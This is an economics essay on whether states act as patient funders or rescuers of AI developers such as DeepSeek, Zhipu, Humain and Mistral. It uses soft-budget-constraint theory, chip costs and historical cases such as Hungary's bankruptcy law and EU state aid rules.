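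The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* noted that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part, and 毕 (2026), in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*, puts their share at 27 per cent. That figure can be checked against China's company registry, which lists 31 new investors in the partnership that holds the October shares. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, gives each investor's stake in the partnership. Tencent owns 9.5653 per cent and reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, so the investors must have paid about 104.5 billion in total. On that basis, the state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom paid 8 billion and 3 billion. These two, the brokers CITIC Securities and CICC, an investor linked to the insurer China Life and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC together own about 26.5 per cent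 of the partnership. Adding the 1 billion yuan that the national AI fund reportedly invested again brings the state's share of the round to 27 per cent. That 1 billion also explains the difference between 104.5 billion and 105.5 billion, which suggests that the fund again bought its shares directly.

Again, no one in the partnership had voting rights, 郭 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Liang owns 99 per cent of the company that manages the partnership, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the state institutions' investment in October bought a little under 5 per cent of DeepSeek, about the same stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the US government.

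Private outsiders put in about 30 billion yuan in June and 77 billion in October, so the jump from 2 to 27 per cent probably does not mean that the state was replacing private investors who had lost confidence. 杨's sources say the company could choose its funders, and that it rejected some would-be investors and told others that the terms were not negotiable. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure.

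Liang does not seem to have expected a rescue either. An unofficial transcript of his meeting with investors before the June round, which he has not confirmed, quotes him as saying that "the government won't give me a single cent". According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he also said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would concentrate on selling access to its existing models, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company. A founder asking private investors for money has reason to sound self-reliant, so the remark proves little by itself. DeepSeek's later actions are better evidence. According to 毕, it doubled the size of the second round partly because chips had become more expensive and partly to prepare for a possible AI crash. It would have had less reason to save for a crash if Liang had counted on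 the ministry's help.

The two rounds brought in about 156 billion yuan, enough to cover losses at the early-2026 rate for more than a century. DeepSeek plainly intends to spend much faster. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) mentions model training, recruitment and a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek's managers have told potential investors that research will come before short-term commercialisation. Investors who accept that priority, have no votes and cannot withdraw their money are supplying patient capital.

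### Other Chinese developers

Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, has relied more on the state. In March 2025, investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan. Zhipu lost 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 and 4.72 billion in 2025, when its revenue was 724 million, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

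Zhipu's investors had every reason to expect losses when they invested, whereas a rescue covers a loss that exceeds the plan. Its funding therefore differs from the Hungarian pattern, although in both cases more public money was followed by a bigger loss. Private money also took over from public money. Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June its market value was $95 billion, more than 300 times its annual revenue at the time. In the first half of 2026 it lost 2 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. That is about 2 yuan for each yuan of revenue, compared with more than 12 a year earlier. Sales through its online platform made up 86 per cent of revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*, while sales of models that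 customers run on their own machines fell by more than half.

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that listed in the same week, depends mostly on private investors such as Alibaba and Tencent. Its prospectus showed revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and an adjusted loss of $186 million, which excludes items such as changes in the value of investors' shares. For the first half of 2026, TechNode reported revenue of about $117 million and gross profit, before research and other overheads, of $20.8 million. The shares of both companies later fell sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell. If either company needs money while its shares are low and only state funds will provide it, that will reveal more about its budget constraint than these accounts do.

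Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, raised about $2 billion in a round that included China Mobile and a Beijing city fund. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told China Daily that such investments also reflect "the strategic value of technological self-sufficiency". A funder that counts strategic value as well as profit will keep funding a developer at lower odds of success than a private investor would accept, as in the earlier worked example of a race, but it can still stop.

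Baichuan, a Chinese developer with state shareholders, has already stopped competing in general-purpose AI models. It raised 5 billion yuan in 2024 from investors that included state funds in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, but the next year it cut back its other work to concentrate on medical AI. There is no sign that its state investors paid it to keep competing with DeepSeek.

The state telecom companies are harder to judge because their published accounts do not show what their AI models cost or earn. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom all train their own models, and China Telecom trained one of its largest entirely on Chinese chips. The companies fund this work from their phone and internet profits, much as Google funds its models from advertising. China Mobile alone made a profit of about 138 billion yuan in 2024, nearly 150 times what DeepSeek lost in 2025. A failing model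 could therefore survive for years without anyone outside the company noticing. The government has also told its largest firms to develop AI, so managers can blame their own mistakes on that order, an excuse that Hu, Lin and Yan described in Chinese state industry.

Yet the telecom companies let better models compete with their own. All three began offering DeepSeek's models on their cloud services in early 2025, and two have now bought shares in DeepSeek.

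### Gulf and French developers

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), owns Humain, which was founded in May 2025. Humain develops an Arabic language model called ALLaM, but most of its planned spending is on data centres that it will largely rent to others, including xAI. Humain publishes no detailed accounts. In January 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed in outline to finance up to $1.2 billion of Humain's construction. Nobody has published the interest rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the terms are soft.

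Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and the PIF. If the PIF refused to fund Humain, he would be turning down a company he launched, and protecting an official's reputation is one of the strongest motives for rescue. However, the PIF has recently stopped paying for other projects he championed. It wrote down its giant building projects by about $8 billion in its 2024 accounts, and in January 2026 it reportedly suspended work on the Mukaab, a 400-metre cube-shaped tower in Riyadh. Lower oil revenue seems to have made the fund stricter than its ownership would suggest.

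In Abu Dhabi, too, the person who would decide whether to rescue a failing AI company also chairs it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs the AI company G42 as well as MGX and the emirate's largest sovereign fund. But G42 has private co-owners, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and it sells services to customers at home and abroad. G42 doesn't publish full accounts, so it isn't clear whether it makes a loss.

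Abu Dhabi's best-known models, the Falcon series, come from a government research institute. Falcon 180B was among the strongest openly available models when the institute released it in September 2023, but competitors overtook it within months. The institute then turned to much smaller models, most of which can run on a single machine. This is closest to a planned subsidy, because Abu Dhabi kept funding the institute's research after Falcon lost its lead but did not pay whatever it would have cost to regain that lead.

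Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, has held shares in the Paris AI developer Mistral since Mistral's first funding round in 2023. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Bpifrance and several private investors supplied the remaining €400 million, so the state can have supplied only a small part of the round. The French armed forces also buy Mistral's models, but these purchases are a subsidy only if they overpay.

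France's treatment of Atos suggests what might happen if Mistral failed. When Atos, a large French computing company, could not pay its debts in 2024, its shareholders lost almost everything. The following year the state agreed to buy its supercomputer business for about €400 million. A government that wanted to keep Mistral's researchers and models in France could likewise buy the business without rescuing its shareholders.

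The nearest European case of a developer giving up is Aleph Alpha, which was Germany's great hope in language models and was supported by politicians and industry. In 2024 its founder said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The German government did not pay the company to keep competing, and it turned to helping customers use other developers' models.

### How to classify them

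The most important signs of a soft budget would be new money after a missed target, loans on terms no bank would offer, and no developers going out of business.

| Developer | Who has covered the losses | Signs so far | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, then mostly private investors | More offers of money than it accepted | Patient capital |
| Zhipu | Private investors and city governments, then the stock market | New money as losses grew, but no known missed target | Patient capital |
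| MiniMax | Private investors, then the stock market | None | Patient capital |
| State telecom companies | Their own phone and internet profits | No separate accounts for models | Cannot tell |
| Humain | The PIF | State financing on unpublished terms | Patient capital on paper, too young to tell |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi investors and Microsoft | The same man chairs firm and funder | Cannot tell |
| Falcon | Abu Dhabi's government | Funding continued, ambitions shrank | Planned subsidy |
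| Mistral | Mostly private investors | None | Patient capital |

None of these developers is a clear case of expected rescue, but the record is far too short to rule it out. Kornai and Matits had six years of accounts from every Hungarian state firm. Most of these AI developers are less than ten years old, and they raised their money during a boom, when private investors were also eager to invest. No developer in the table is known to have asked its government for money after private investors refused. Some governments have let developers drop out of the competition, as Baichuan and Aleph Alpha did, but both companies survived by changing their business, so nobody had to decide whether to let them close.

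### What a year at the frontier would cost a state

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026. A government that wanted to cover a developer's losses on that scale would have to provide a similar sum every year.

| Source of money | Approximate size | How $45 billion compares |
|---|---|---|
| China's annual public budget | $4.5 trillion | 1 per cent |
| China's national AI fund, over its whole life | $9 billion | Five times as much |
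| Saudi Arabia's 2026 budget | $350 billion | 13 per cent |
| PIF assets | $900 billion | 5 per cent |
| UAE federal budget for 2026 | $25 billion | Almost twice as much |
| Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds | More than $1.5 trillion | 3 per cent or less |
| Bpifrance's AI plan to 2029 | $12 billion | Nearly four times as much |

China could pay this without much difficulty, though not from the fund it created for the purpose. Abu Dhabi could also afford it for many years. Saudi Arabia would find it hard, despite the PIF's size, because much of the fund is in companies and building projects that it cannot sell quickly. The kingdom planned a budget deficit of about $44 billion for 2026, and funding one such developer would double it. France could borrow the money, but it already runs a large deficit and would have to justify giving a software company more than half as much as it gives its armed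 forces.

Funding one developer also costs much less than matching the American industry. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at least $720 billion in 2026, which is twice Saudi Arabia's government budget and about a sixth of China's.

Governments have so far provided much less than they could afford. In October, Chinese state institutions put 28.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek. That was an extraordinary sum for a Chinese start-up at the time, but it would fund OpenAI for only about five weeks. Either these governments value winning less than the endurance argument requires, or something other than money is limiting their developers.

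### What money cannot readily buy

Access to advanced chips is the most obvious possible limit. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and 毕 reports that this raises prices there. In the four months of DeepSeek's second round, the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek had spent the entire 105.5 billion yuan on these servers at the higher price, it would have got about 44,000 chips, while a buyer in most other countries could have got more than 220,000 for the same money. A Chinese funder therefore has to tolerate roughly five times the loss for the same computing power, if it can buy the chips at all.

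Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's strongest chip has about half the performance of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and a shortage of the fast memory these chips need limits production. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

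*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, with Colossus 2, the largest in the world, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The Huawei site has only about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. This is because Huawei makes too few chips, and they do less work for each unit of electricity. China has plenty of land and electricity, so neither explains the difference.

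When the supply of chips is fixed, subsidising the buyers mostly raises the price. Suppose Chinese developers can obtain 200,000 chips in a year and have 40 billion yuan to spend on them. The price will settle near 200,000 yuan each. If a ministry gives the developers another 20 billion, they will bid the price up to 300,000 yuan and still have 200,000 chips. If the ministry gives the money to only one developer, that developer can outbid the others for chips, so state backing can decide which Chinese developer is strongest without making China stronger as a whole. Liang complained in the unofficial transcript that China had far too many companies building the same kind of model, which spread its resources thinly. He expected three or four to remain.

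To increase the total supply of chips, the state has to fund chipmakers instead, and new factories take years to build. Chip factories are expensive and their next generation is fairly predictable, and South Korea's patience with Hynix worked in this kind of business. But a state that funded chip factories and AI developers at the same time would be covering the losses of both, and its spending on the developers would achieve little until the factories succeeded.

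The Gulf states can buy American chips at ordinary prices, but only with the US government's permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. At about $70,000 a chip, including its share of the rest of the server, each full allocation would have cost around $2.5 billion, less than Humain paid for its shares in xAI. Much of the capacity will serve American companies. OpenAI, for example, is to use the first part of G42's campus in Abu Dhabi.

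Some obstacles are unrelated to chips. Models learn a good deal from examples that skilled people write or check, and according to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek started this work much later than the Americans. He said more money would not speed it up because DeepSeek already had enough capital to expand as fast as possible. He expected the problem to be largely solved within a year.

### Why following is cheap

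A developer that is content to stay behind the leading models needs far fewer resources. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on one test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At a 13-fold annual decline, a state-backed developer that loses $130 million one year by giving away a service could offer the same quality the next year for a loss of about $10 million.

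That estimate concerns the cost of running models. Training them has become cheaper as well, though more slowly. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold a year. If a follower could use all the new methods as soon as the leader did, the share of the leader's original computing power that it needed would depend only on how far behind it was willing to be:

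share = 6^(−months behind ÷ 12).

| Months behind the leader | Share of the leader's computing power needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 64% |
| 6 | 41% |
| 12 | 17% |
| 18 | 7% |
| 24 | 3% |

DeepSeek fits this pattern fairly well. In July 2026 it reportedly told investors that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. The figures come from meeting minutes that Zhang describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed them. By the formula, a developer 18 months behind would need about a fifteenth of the leaders' computing power. DeepSeek has published important methods of its own, but most of its famous efficiency is what one would expect of any competent follower.

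A follower also wastes less on ideas that fail, because it can see which ideas worked for the leader. In Qian and Xu's terms, it is working in a mature science, where soft budgets do little harm. So the carelessness that comes from expecting a rescue would probably hurt a follower less than it would a leader.

This requires very little tolerance for losses. Two and a half days of China Mobile's 2024 profits would have covered DeepSeek's entire 2025 loss. A developer can sustain a loss that small without the backing of an unusually patient state, as DeepSeek did.

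### Why leading is not

DeepSeek now aims to be three to six months behind the leader instead of 18, according to the minutes. By the formula, that would raise its needs from 7 per cent of the leader's computing power to between 41 and 64 per cent, or six to nine times as much, while the leader's own computing power keeps growing. This helps explain why a company with such small losses suddenly raised 156 billion yuan. The Information traced the first round to DeepSeek's alarm at Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

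The amount of computing power a leading developer needs is less certain than it seems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better methods have contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in July. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and DeepSeek gets 40 per cent of that in practice, the company could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five months.

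The minutes record a more pessimistic view. Liang reportedly said that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, some ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new money on computing. But a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so 800 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would also require about 10²⁶ operations. Liang may have been assuming far more training data, or a great deal of reinforcement learning afterwards. He may also have been relying on public estimates of American training runs, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude.

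A single training run is only part of what a developer spends, though. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Suppose each new idea has a 1 per cent chance of being an advance, and the leader has enough computing power to test 200 ideas a year. The leader then has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one advance that year. A rival with a twentieth of the computing power can test only ten ideas and has about a 10 per cent chance. The rival can copy an advance at little cost once somebody publishes it or others work it out, but it will seldom be the first to find one.

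Liang doubts that all research works this way. He considers the search for models that keep learning after training the central unsolved problem, and in the transcript he says it needs ideas and very few chips. If he is right, a small developer might take the lead with one good idea, which US export controls could not prevent and a patient state could do little to bring about. If Kaplan is right, a state that wants its developer to lead has to supply chips on a scale that China cannot yet manufacture and the Gulf can buy only with American consent.

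A crash that drove out private American developers would remove the strongest competitors for new chips and make used data centres cheap. This would help Abu Dhabi more than Beijing as long as export controls lasted. But the remaining state-backed developers would have to fund discoveries themselves, and the loss tolerance they needed as followers would no longer be enough.

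## How a refusal to rescue can be made believable

In November 1970 John Davies, Britain's industry minister, told Parliament that the government would not prop up "lame ducks". Three months later the engine maker Rolls-Royce ran out of money, and the government bought its aircraft-engine business. A year after that it put £35 million into failing shipyards on the Clyde. Davies's promise was easy to make because keeping it became difficult only once the firms had failed.

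Managers who have seen a few such reversals will ignore the next announcement. They will believe a refusal only if the funder will no longer prefer a rescue after a failure, or if someone with different preferences now makes the decision.

### Why a second lender helps

Dividing the money between lenders can make a refusal believable even when every lender cares only about profit. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a lender also monitors the project, which makes success more likely. Suppose that refinancing a poor project costs 1 and success would return 3, and that monitoring which gives the project a probability a of success costs 2a². A lender with enough money for both periods keeps the whole return, so it chooses a to maximise

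3a − 2a².

The best choice is a = 0.75. The project is then worth 2.25 − 1.125 = 1.125, more than the 1 that refinancing costs, so the lender refinances.

Now suppose that the first lender has no money left, and an outside lender must supply the second payment in return for a sum D if the project succeeds. The first lender keeps only 3 − D of a success but still bears the whole cost of monitoring, so it chooses a = (3 − D)/4. The outsider cannot observe the monitoring, but it can work out what the first lender will do. It expects to recover

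D × (3 − D)/4,

which is never more than 0.5625, the value at D = 1.5. If the outsider asks for more than 1.5, the first lender monitors so little that the outsider recovers less. Nobody lends 1 to get back 0.5625, so the project closes. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and do not apply.

The refusal depends on the outsider being unable to see how much the first lender monitored. If the first lender could prove that it had monitored at 0.75, the outsider would need only 1.33 from a success to break even, and both lenders would agree to continue. An auditor who made the monitoring visible would therefore soften the budget constraint.

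Dividing the credit stops only some poor projects. With the same costs, a single lender refinances whenever success would return more than about 2.83, and the outsider lends whenever it would return at least 4, so the division stops only projects whose returns would fall between those figures. It also works only if the first lender cannot or will not pay again by itself, which is seldom true of a government. Two state banks do not count as two lenders if the finance ministry replenishes the funds of both. A guarantee also undoes the arrangement. If the government promised to repay 70 per cent of the outsider's loan after a failure, the outsider could ask for 1.5, break even and keep the project going.

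### Investors who cannot agree

Huang and Xu (1998), in *Financing Mechanisms and R&D Investment*, dropped the assumption that the first investor runs out of money. In their theory, co-investors with different information and interests cannot agree on how to save a bad project, so they close it.

Guo and colleagues develop the idea with the example of a gene-therapy drug for heart disease. A drug company knows how strong the demand is, and a venture investor knows what the therapy costs to make. When the project disappoints, they could narrow it to fewer heart conditions or mix gene therapy with older methods, and choosing well requires both pieces of knowledge. Finishing costs 109 either way. If demand is strong, the returns are:

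| Plan | Drug company | Venture investor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the target | 47 | 65 | 112 |
| Mix the methods | 48 | 40 | 88 |

A single owner who knew everything would narrow the target and gain 3, so it could not credibly threaten to close the project. As a partner, the drug company prefers mixing, which is worth 1 more to it although mixing would lose the two investors 21 in total, so it has a reason to understate demand. The venture investor could offer to pay for an honest answer, but under the model's assumptions no payment scheme produces both the truth and the right plan in every case. If the partners guessed, with a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly, they would expect to get back only 104.8 of the 109 they put in, so they close the project.

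A single owner might try paying managers to admit early that a project is failing. This does not work in the model, because a reward large enough to tempt managers of poor projects would also tempt managers of good ones to claim it.

To test the theory, Guo and colleagues took 271 firms that had each won American approval for at least one new type of drug between 1998 and 2018. For a given year, they counted the research alliances each firm had formed five to ten years earlier. Having ten more alliances was associated with a 1.9 per cent higher chance of an approval, and the relationship held after they controlled for lasting differences between firms. But they did not observe any firm stopping a project, which is the step the theory is about. A firm with ten more alliances also has ten more attempts at a drug, which would produce more approvals even if it never stopped a project. And because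 every firm in the sample had succeeded at least once, they could not test whether alliances separate successful firms from those that never produced a drug.

A 2004 study that did observe such decisions points partly the other way. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs through clinical trials. Small firms without an approved drug were more likely than established companies to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second, and their drugs then had worse results in that phase. Their managers seemed unwilling to give up the only promising drug they had, especially when the firm had plenty of cash. So independence does not make a firm quick to stop a project if it has the money to continue.

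### Other uses for the money

A funder also finds it easier to refuse when it has a better project to fund. The economists Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland modelled this in 1998 to explain bank lending in the former socialist countries. Suppose a bank has 1 to lend. It can refinance an old project and get back 1.125, or fund a new one that returns 1.5 if it is good and nothing if it is poor. It will abandon the old project if more than three-quarters of the new ones are good. Early in the transition, good new borrowers were scarce, so banks kept lending to old ones. Refusal can reinforce itself, because entrepreneurs with poor projects stop applying once they expect closure, which improves the pool of new projects.

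NASA used this kind of competition when it paid for new cargo spacecraft. In 2006 it agreed to pay two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, only as they passed set milestones. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise the private money that its agreement required, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007, after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and offered the rest to other bidders. Orbital Sciences won $170 million of it, and both Orbital and SpaceX later delivered cargo to the International Space Station. NASA could refuse to rescue Rocketplane Kistler partly because the refusal freed money for another company's spacecraft.

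Regions that compete for investment face a similar choice, as Yingyi Qian and Roland argued in 1998. Suppose a county has 100 million yuan to spend. Saving its steelworks would bring local benefits of 120 million. A road would bring residents only 90 million, but it would also attract a factory worth another 50 million from the next county, so the county builds the road. A national ministry would save the steelworks, because the factory is worth the same to the country in either place. Devolution therefore hardens the steelworks' budget, but each county spends 100 million on a road worth 90 million to the country and has less left for clinics and schools. Qian and Roland added that regions must not be able to borrow from the central bank, or each will rescue its own firms at everyone else's expense.

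China offers some support for this. When the government tightened credit in 1989, many township and village enterprises closed, while nearly all large state firms survived. But counties can also compete by subsidising factories, as Yunhe does with its grants to steelmakers. The economists Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman pointed out in 2005 that a poor region with little chance of attracting investment may give up competing, and then nothing restrains it from rescuing the firms it has.

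### Hungary's bankruptcy law

Bankruptcy law can take the decision away from the funder. Gray, Schlorke and Szanyi describe Hungary's unusually strict version in *Hungary's bankruptcy experience, 1992-93*. From January 1992, managers whose firm was more than 90 days late in paying any creditor had eight days to file for reorganisation or liquidation. More than 25,000 cases followed, far more than lawmakers had expected. Szanyi (2001) notes in *Life after Death* that the rule applied even to firms whose customers owed them more than they owed others.

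Hungary's automatic bankruptcy rule lasted eighteen months. According to *Revisiting Hungary's Bankruptcy Episode* (Bonin and Schaffer, 1999), banks and other firms were already refusing to support loss-makers, and the rule mainly worsened a credit shortage. Their earlier study, *Banks, firms, bad debts and bankruptcy in Hungary 1991-4* (1995), found that highly unprofitable firms held about the same share of bank credit throughout 1992, although the banks' recorded bad loans grew enormously that year. Most of the bad loans were therefore old ones that the banks were only then recognising.

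Hungary's bankruptcy law worked better at sorting firms than at closing them. Gray and colleagues found that stronger firms tended to enter reorganisation and come out of it, while firms in liquidation were likely to survive indefinitely. Szanyi reports that more than a year passed, on average, before any assets were sold, and that the administrators had an interest in delay. *A Study of Inefficient Going Concerns in Bankruptcy* found that most of the bankrupt firms in its sample stayed open, at a high cost to creditors, and that three-quarters of those eventually closed anyway. It attributes this to poor court supervision and the way trustees were paid. Hungary had taken the decision to close firms away from reluctant officials, but the trustees who now made it were reluctant too. Some firms also ran up debts to the state budget instead of to the banks, because the state was slower to demand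 payment.

Bonin and Schaffer drew a more hopeful lesson from other parts of the law, which let creditors take control from the managers while the business kept running. A government can refuse a rescue more easily if the factory won't close as a result. Keeping it open depends on finding a capable buyer. In Szanyi's survey of 87 sales by bankrupt firms, a strong buyer, usually a foreign company, was the best predictor that the assets would be put to good use.

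### European limits on state aid

The European Union gives an outside body, the European Commission, the power to forbid a rescue. A member government generally needs the Commission's approval before it helps a particular firm, unless a private investor in its position would have done the same on the same terms. Similarly, loan guarantees that a government sells at a market price do not count as aid, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes public guarantee rules, spotlighting SMEs, unintended beneficiaries* (2026).

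As the refinancing condition shows, a profit-seeking investor with money already in a poor project may rationally put in more. A government in the same position can therefore sometimes pass the private-investor test while carrying out the kind of rescue that attracts poor projects. EU courts have narrowed this gap by disregarding risks that a state took on as a public authority rather than as an investor.

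When the support does count as aid, a second limit applies to firms in difficulty. They can normally receive rescue or restructuring aid only once in ten years, a rule officials call "one time, last time". The rule comes from guidelines issued in 2014. CMS's *Prolongation of the Guidelines on State aid* explains that the Commission has extended them to the end of 2026 while it reviews them.

The Commission enforced the limit against Cyprus Airways. The airline, which was mostly owned by the Cypriot state, had received restructuring aid in 2007 and more support from 2012. In January 2015 the Commission ordered it to repay over €65 million, and it stopped flying the same day. Cyprus depended on emergency loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund at the time, so it was in a weak position to resist.

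The European Commission's rulings against Italy's loans to Alitalia did not stop Italy from continuing to fund an airline, because they came late and applied to companies that were about to disappear. In 2008 the Commission ruled that a €300 million loan was illegal, but the investors who bought Alitalia's best assets did not have to repay it. The Commission ruled against the first of Italy's later loans in September 2021, four years after Italy made the loan and a month before the airline closed. Alitalia's successor, ITA, was not liable for that loan either.

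Rivals can take the Commission to court when they think it has been too lenient, so the limits do not depend entirely on officials. Ryanair challenged the Commission's approval of restructuring aid for Condor, a German airline, and won in 2024, but the Commission says the EU's highest court later overturned that judgment. The Commission also loosens its rules in emergencies. In November 2026 it extended until June 2027 its special rules for sectors hurt by the Middle East crisis, according to *EU eases state aid rules until 2027 as fuel costs squeeze key sectors* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The United States and China have no outside authority with comparable power over their subsidies.

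### Designing a public stake in an AI developer

A government that buys into an AI developer, as Washington has considered doing, could write several of these limits into the purchase. It could release the money at set milestones, for example after an independent laboratory confirms that a model has reached an agreed level. But milestones alone do not make a refusal believable. Under the refinancing condition, officials will still stop after a disappointing result only if the remaining cost exceeds the extra value gained by finishing the project instead of closing it.

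Suppose a project costs $12 billion in total. If it disappoints, the finished project would still be worth $7 billion, while closing it would recover $1 billion. Finishing is therefore worth $6 billion more than closing, and the government will stop after a missed milestone if more than $6 billion remains to be spent. If the deciding milestone comes after $9 billion has been spent, finishing takes only $3 billion more, and everybody knows the government will pay. The deciding milestones must therefore come before half the money is spent.

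The government could also agree to invest only alongside private investors, at the same price and in at least the same amount. If they refused, the public money would stop too. This works only if the private investors bear their own losses and have no reason to invest other than the return they expect. That rules out a chipmaker that expects to sell chips to the developer, and a bank with a public guarantee. Other state institutions would not qualify either because, as Guo and colleagues argue about state firms in socialist economies, a single owner ultimately controls all of them. But a panic among private investors would cut off a good developer too, so a government that adopts this condition gives up the main advantage of patient public money.

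A cap on total support is simple to write but also easy to raise. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit on federal borrowing more than 70 times since 1960. A cap is more believable when the money comes from a fund that cannot borrow and has other applicants, because a second payment to one developer then leaves less for the others, who can complain. By this reasoning, it is harder for China's national AI fund to rescue a developer than it would be for the finance ministry.

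Finally, the stake could be passive, with no seat on the board and no duty to add money. The American government accepted roughly these terms when it bought into Intel. Having no duty to pay is much weaker than being unable to pay, but managers who get fewer orders from the government can blame fewer of their losses on it. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad, spreading its money over thousands of companies and holding no more than 10 per cent of the votes in any of them, so it loses little if one fails. A government could copy that arrangement to give its citizens a share of AI profits, but not to gain influence over a particular developer, and such influence would make its officials feel responsible if the developer failed.

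### Patience without a promise of rescue

Hard limits can also stop slow projects that are worthwhile. In the example with two lenders, suppose success returns 4.1 instead of 3. A single lender would monitor enough to make success certain, spend 4 in total (1 to start, 1 to refinance and 2 on monitoring) and gain 0.1. If an outsider had to supply the second payment, the first lender would monitor only enough for a 62.5 per cent chance of success. After paying the outsider and the cost of monitoring, it would recover only about 0.78 of its initial 1, so it would never start the project.

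Dewatripont and Maskin show how a whole economy can settle into this kind of short-termism. When banks are small, capable entrepreneurs choose quick projects with moderate profits because they doubt anyone will refinance long ones. Banks then have good reason to stay small, since a large bank would attract mostly poor long projects. An economy of large banks and long projects is also possible, and in their model it can leave everyone better off, even after the banks pay for some failures. They thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies seemed to plan further ahead than American and British ones.

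A funder can be patient for a period it has fixed in advance. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, gave biologists five years of funding, was lenient at the first review, and reduced the money gradually if it decided to stop. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared these biologists with similarly accomplished ones on shorter and stricter government grants. The institute's biologists produced nearly twice as many papers among the most cited 1 per cent. The institute did not choose them at random, so some of the difference may reflect how well it chose. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the view that patience requires an open-ended promise.

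For AI, this suggests spacing milestones far apart where research is uncertain, and keeping early payments small enough that the funder can afford to lose them. Research on models that keep learning after training, for example, may show no measurable progress for years. A government could fund several small teams to work on it for five years without promising further funding.

### When the race is a matter of national security

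The British government bought Rolls-Royce's engine business partly because the country's armed forces depended on it. Security concerns can undermine every limit described so far. In the $12 billion project, if officials thought even a disappointing result would add $10 billion worth of security, finishing would be worth $17 billion to them. They would stop only if more than $16 billion remained to be spent, which exceeds the entire budget, so a threat to stop at a milestone would not be believable at any date.

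Security rules also weaken limits on rescues indirectly. They exclude foreign co-investors and reduce the number of permitted buyers, so closing a firm would recover less. If test results are secret, outsiders cannot tell when a developer has missed a milestone. The EU treaty allows governments to set aside the state aid rules for arms production when they consider their essential security at stake.

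Defence ministries do sometimes refuse. In January 1991 Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, cancelled the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy. Its makers, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, had far overrun their fixed-price contract and wanted relief, and Cheney complained that nobody could tell him how much more the aircraft would cost. The contractors fought the decision in court until 2014. The Cold War was ending, which made the aircraft less urgent, and the Navy could keep buying another attack aircraft, the F/A-18. NASA also had other companies it could use when it dropped Rocketplane Kistler.

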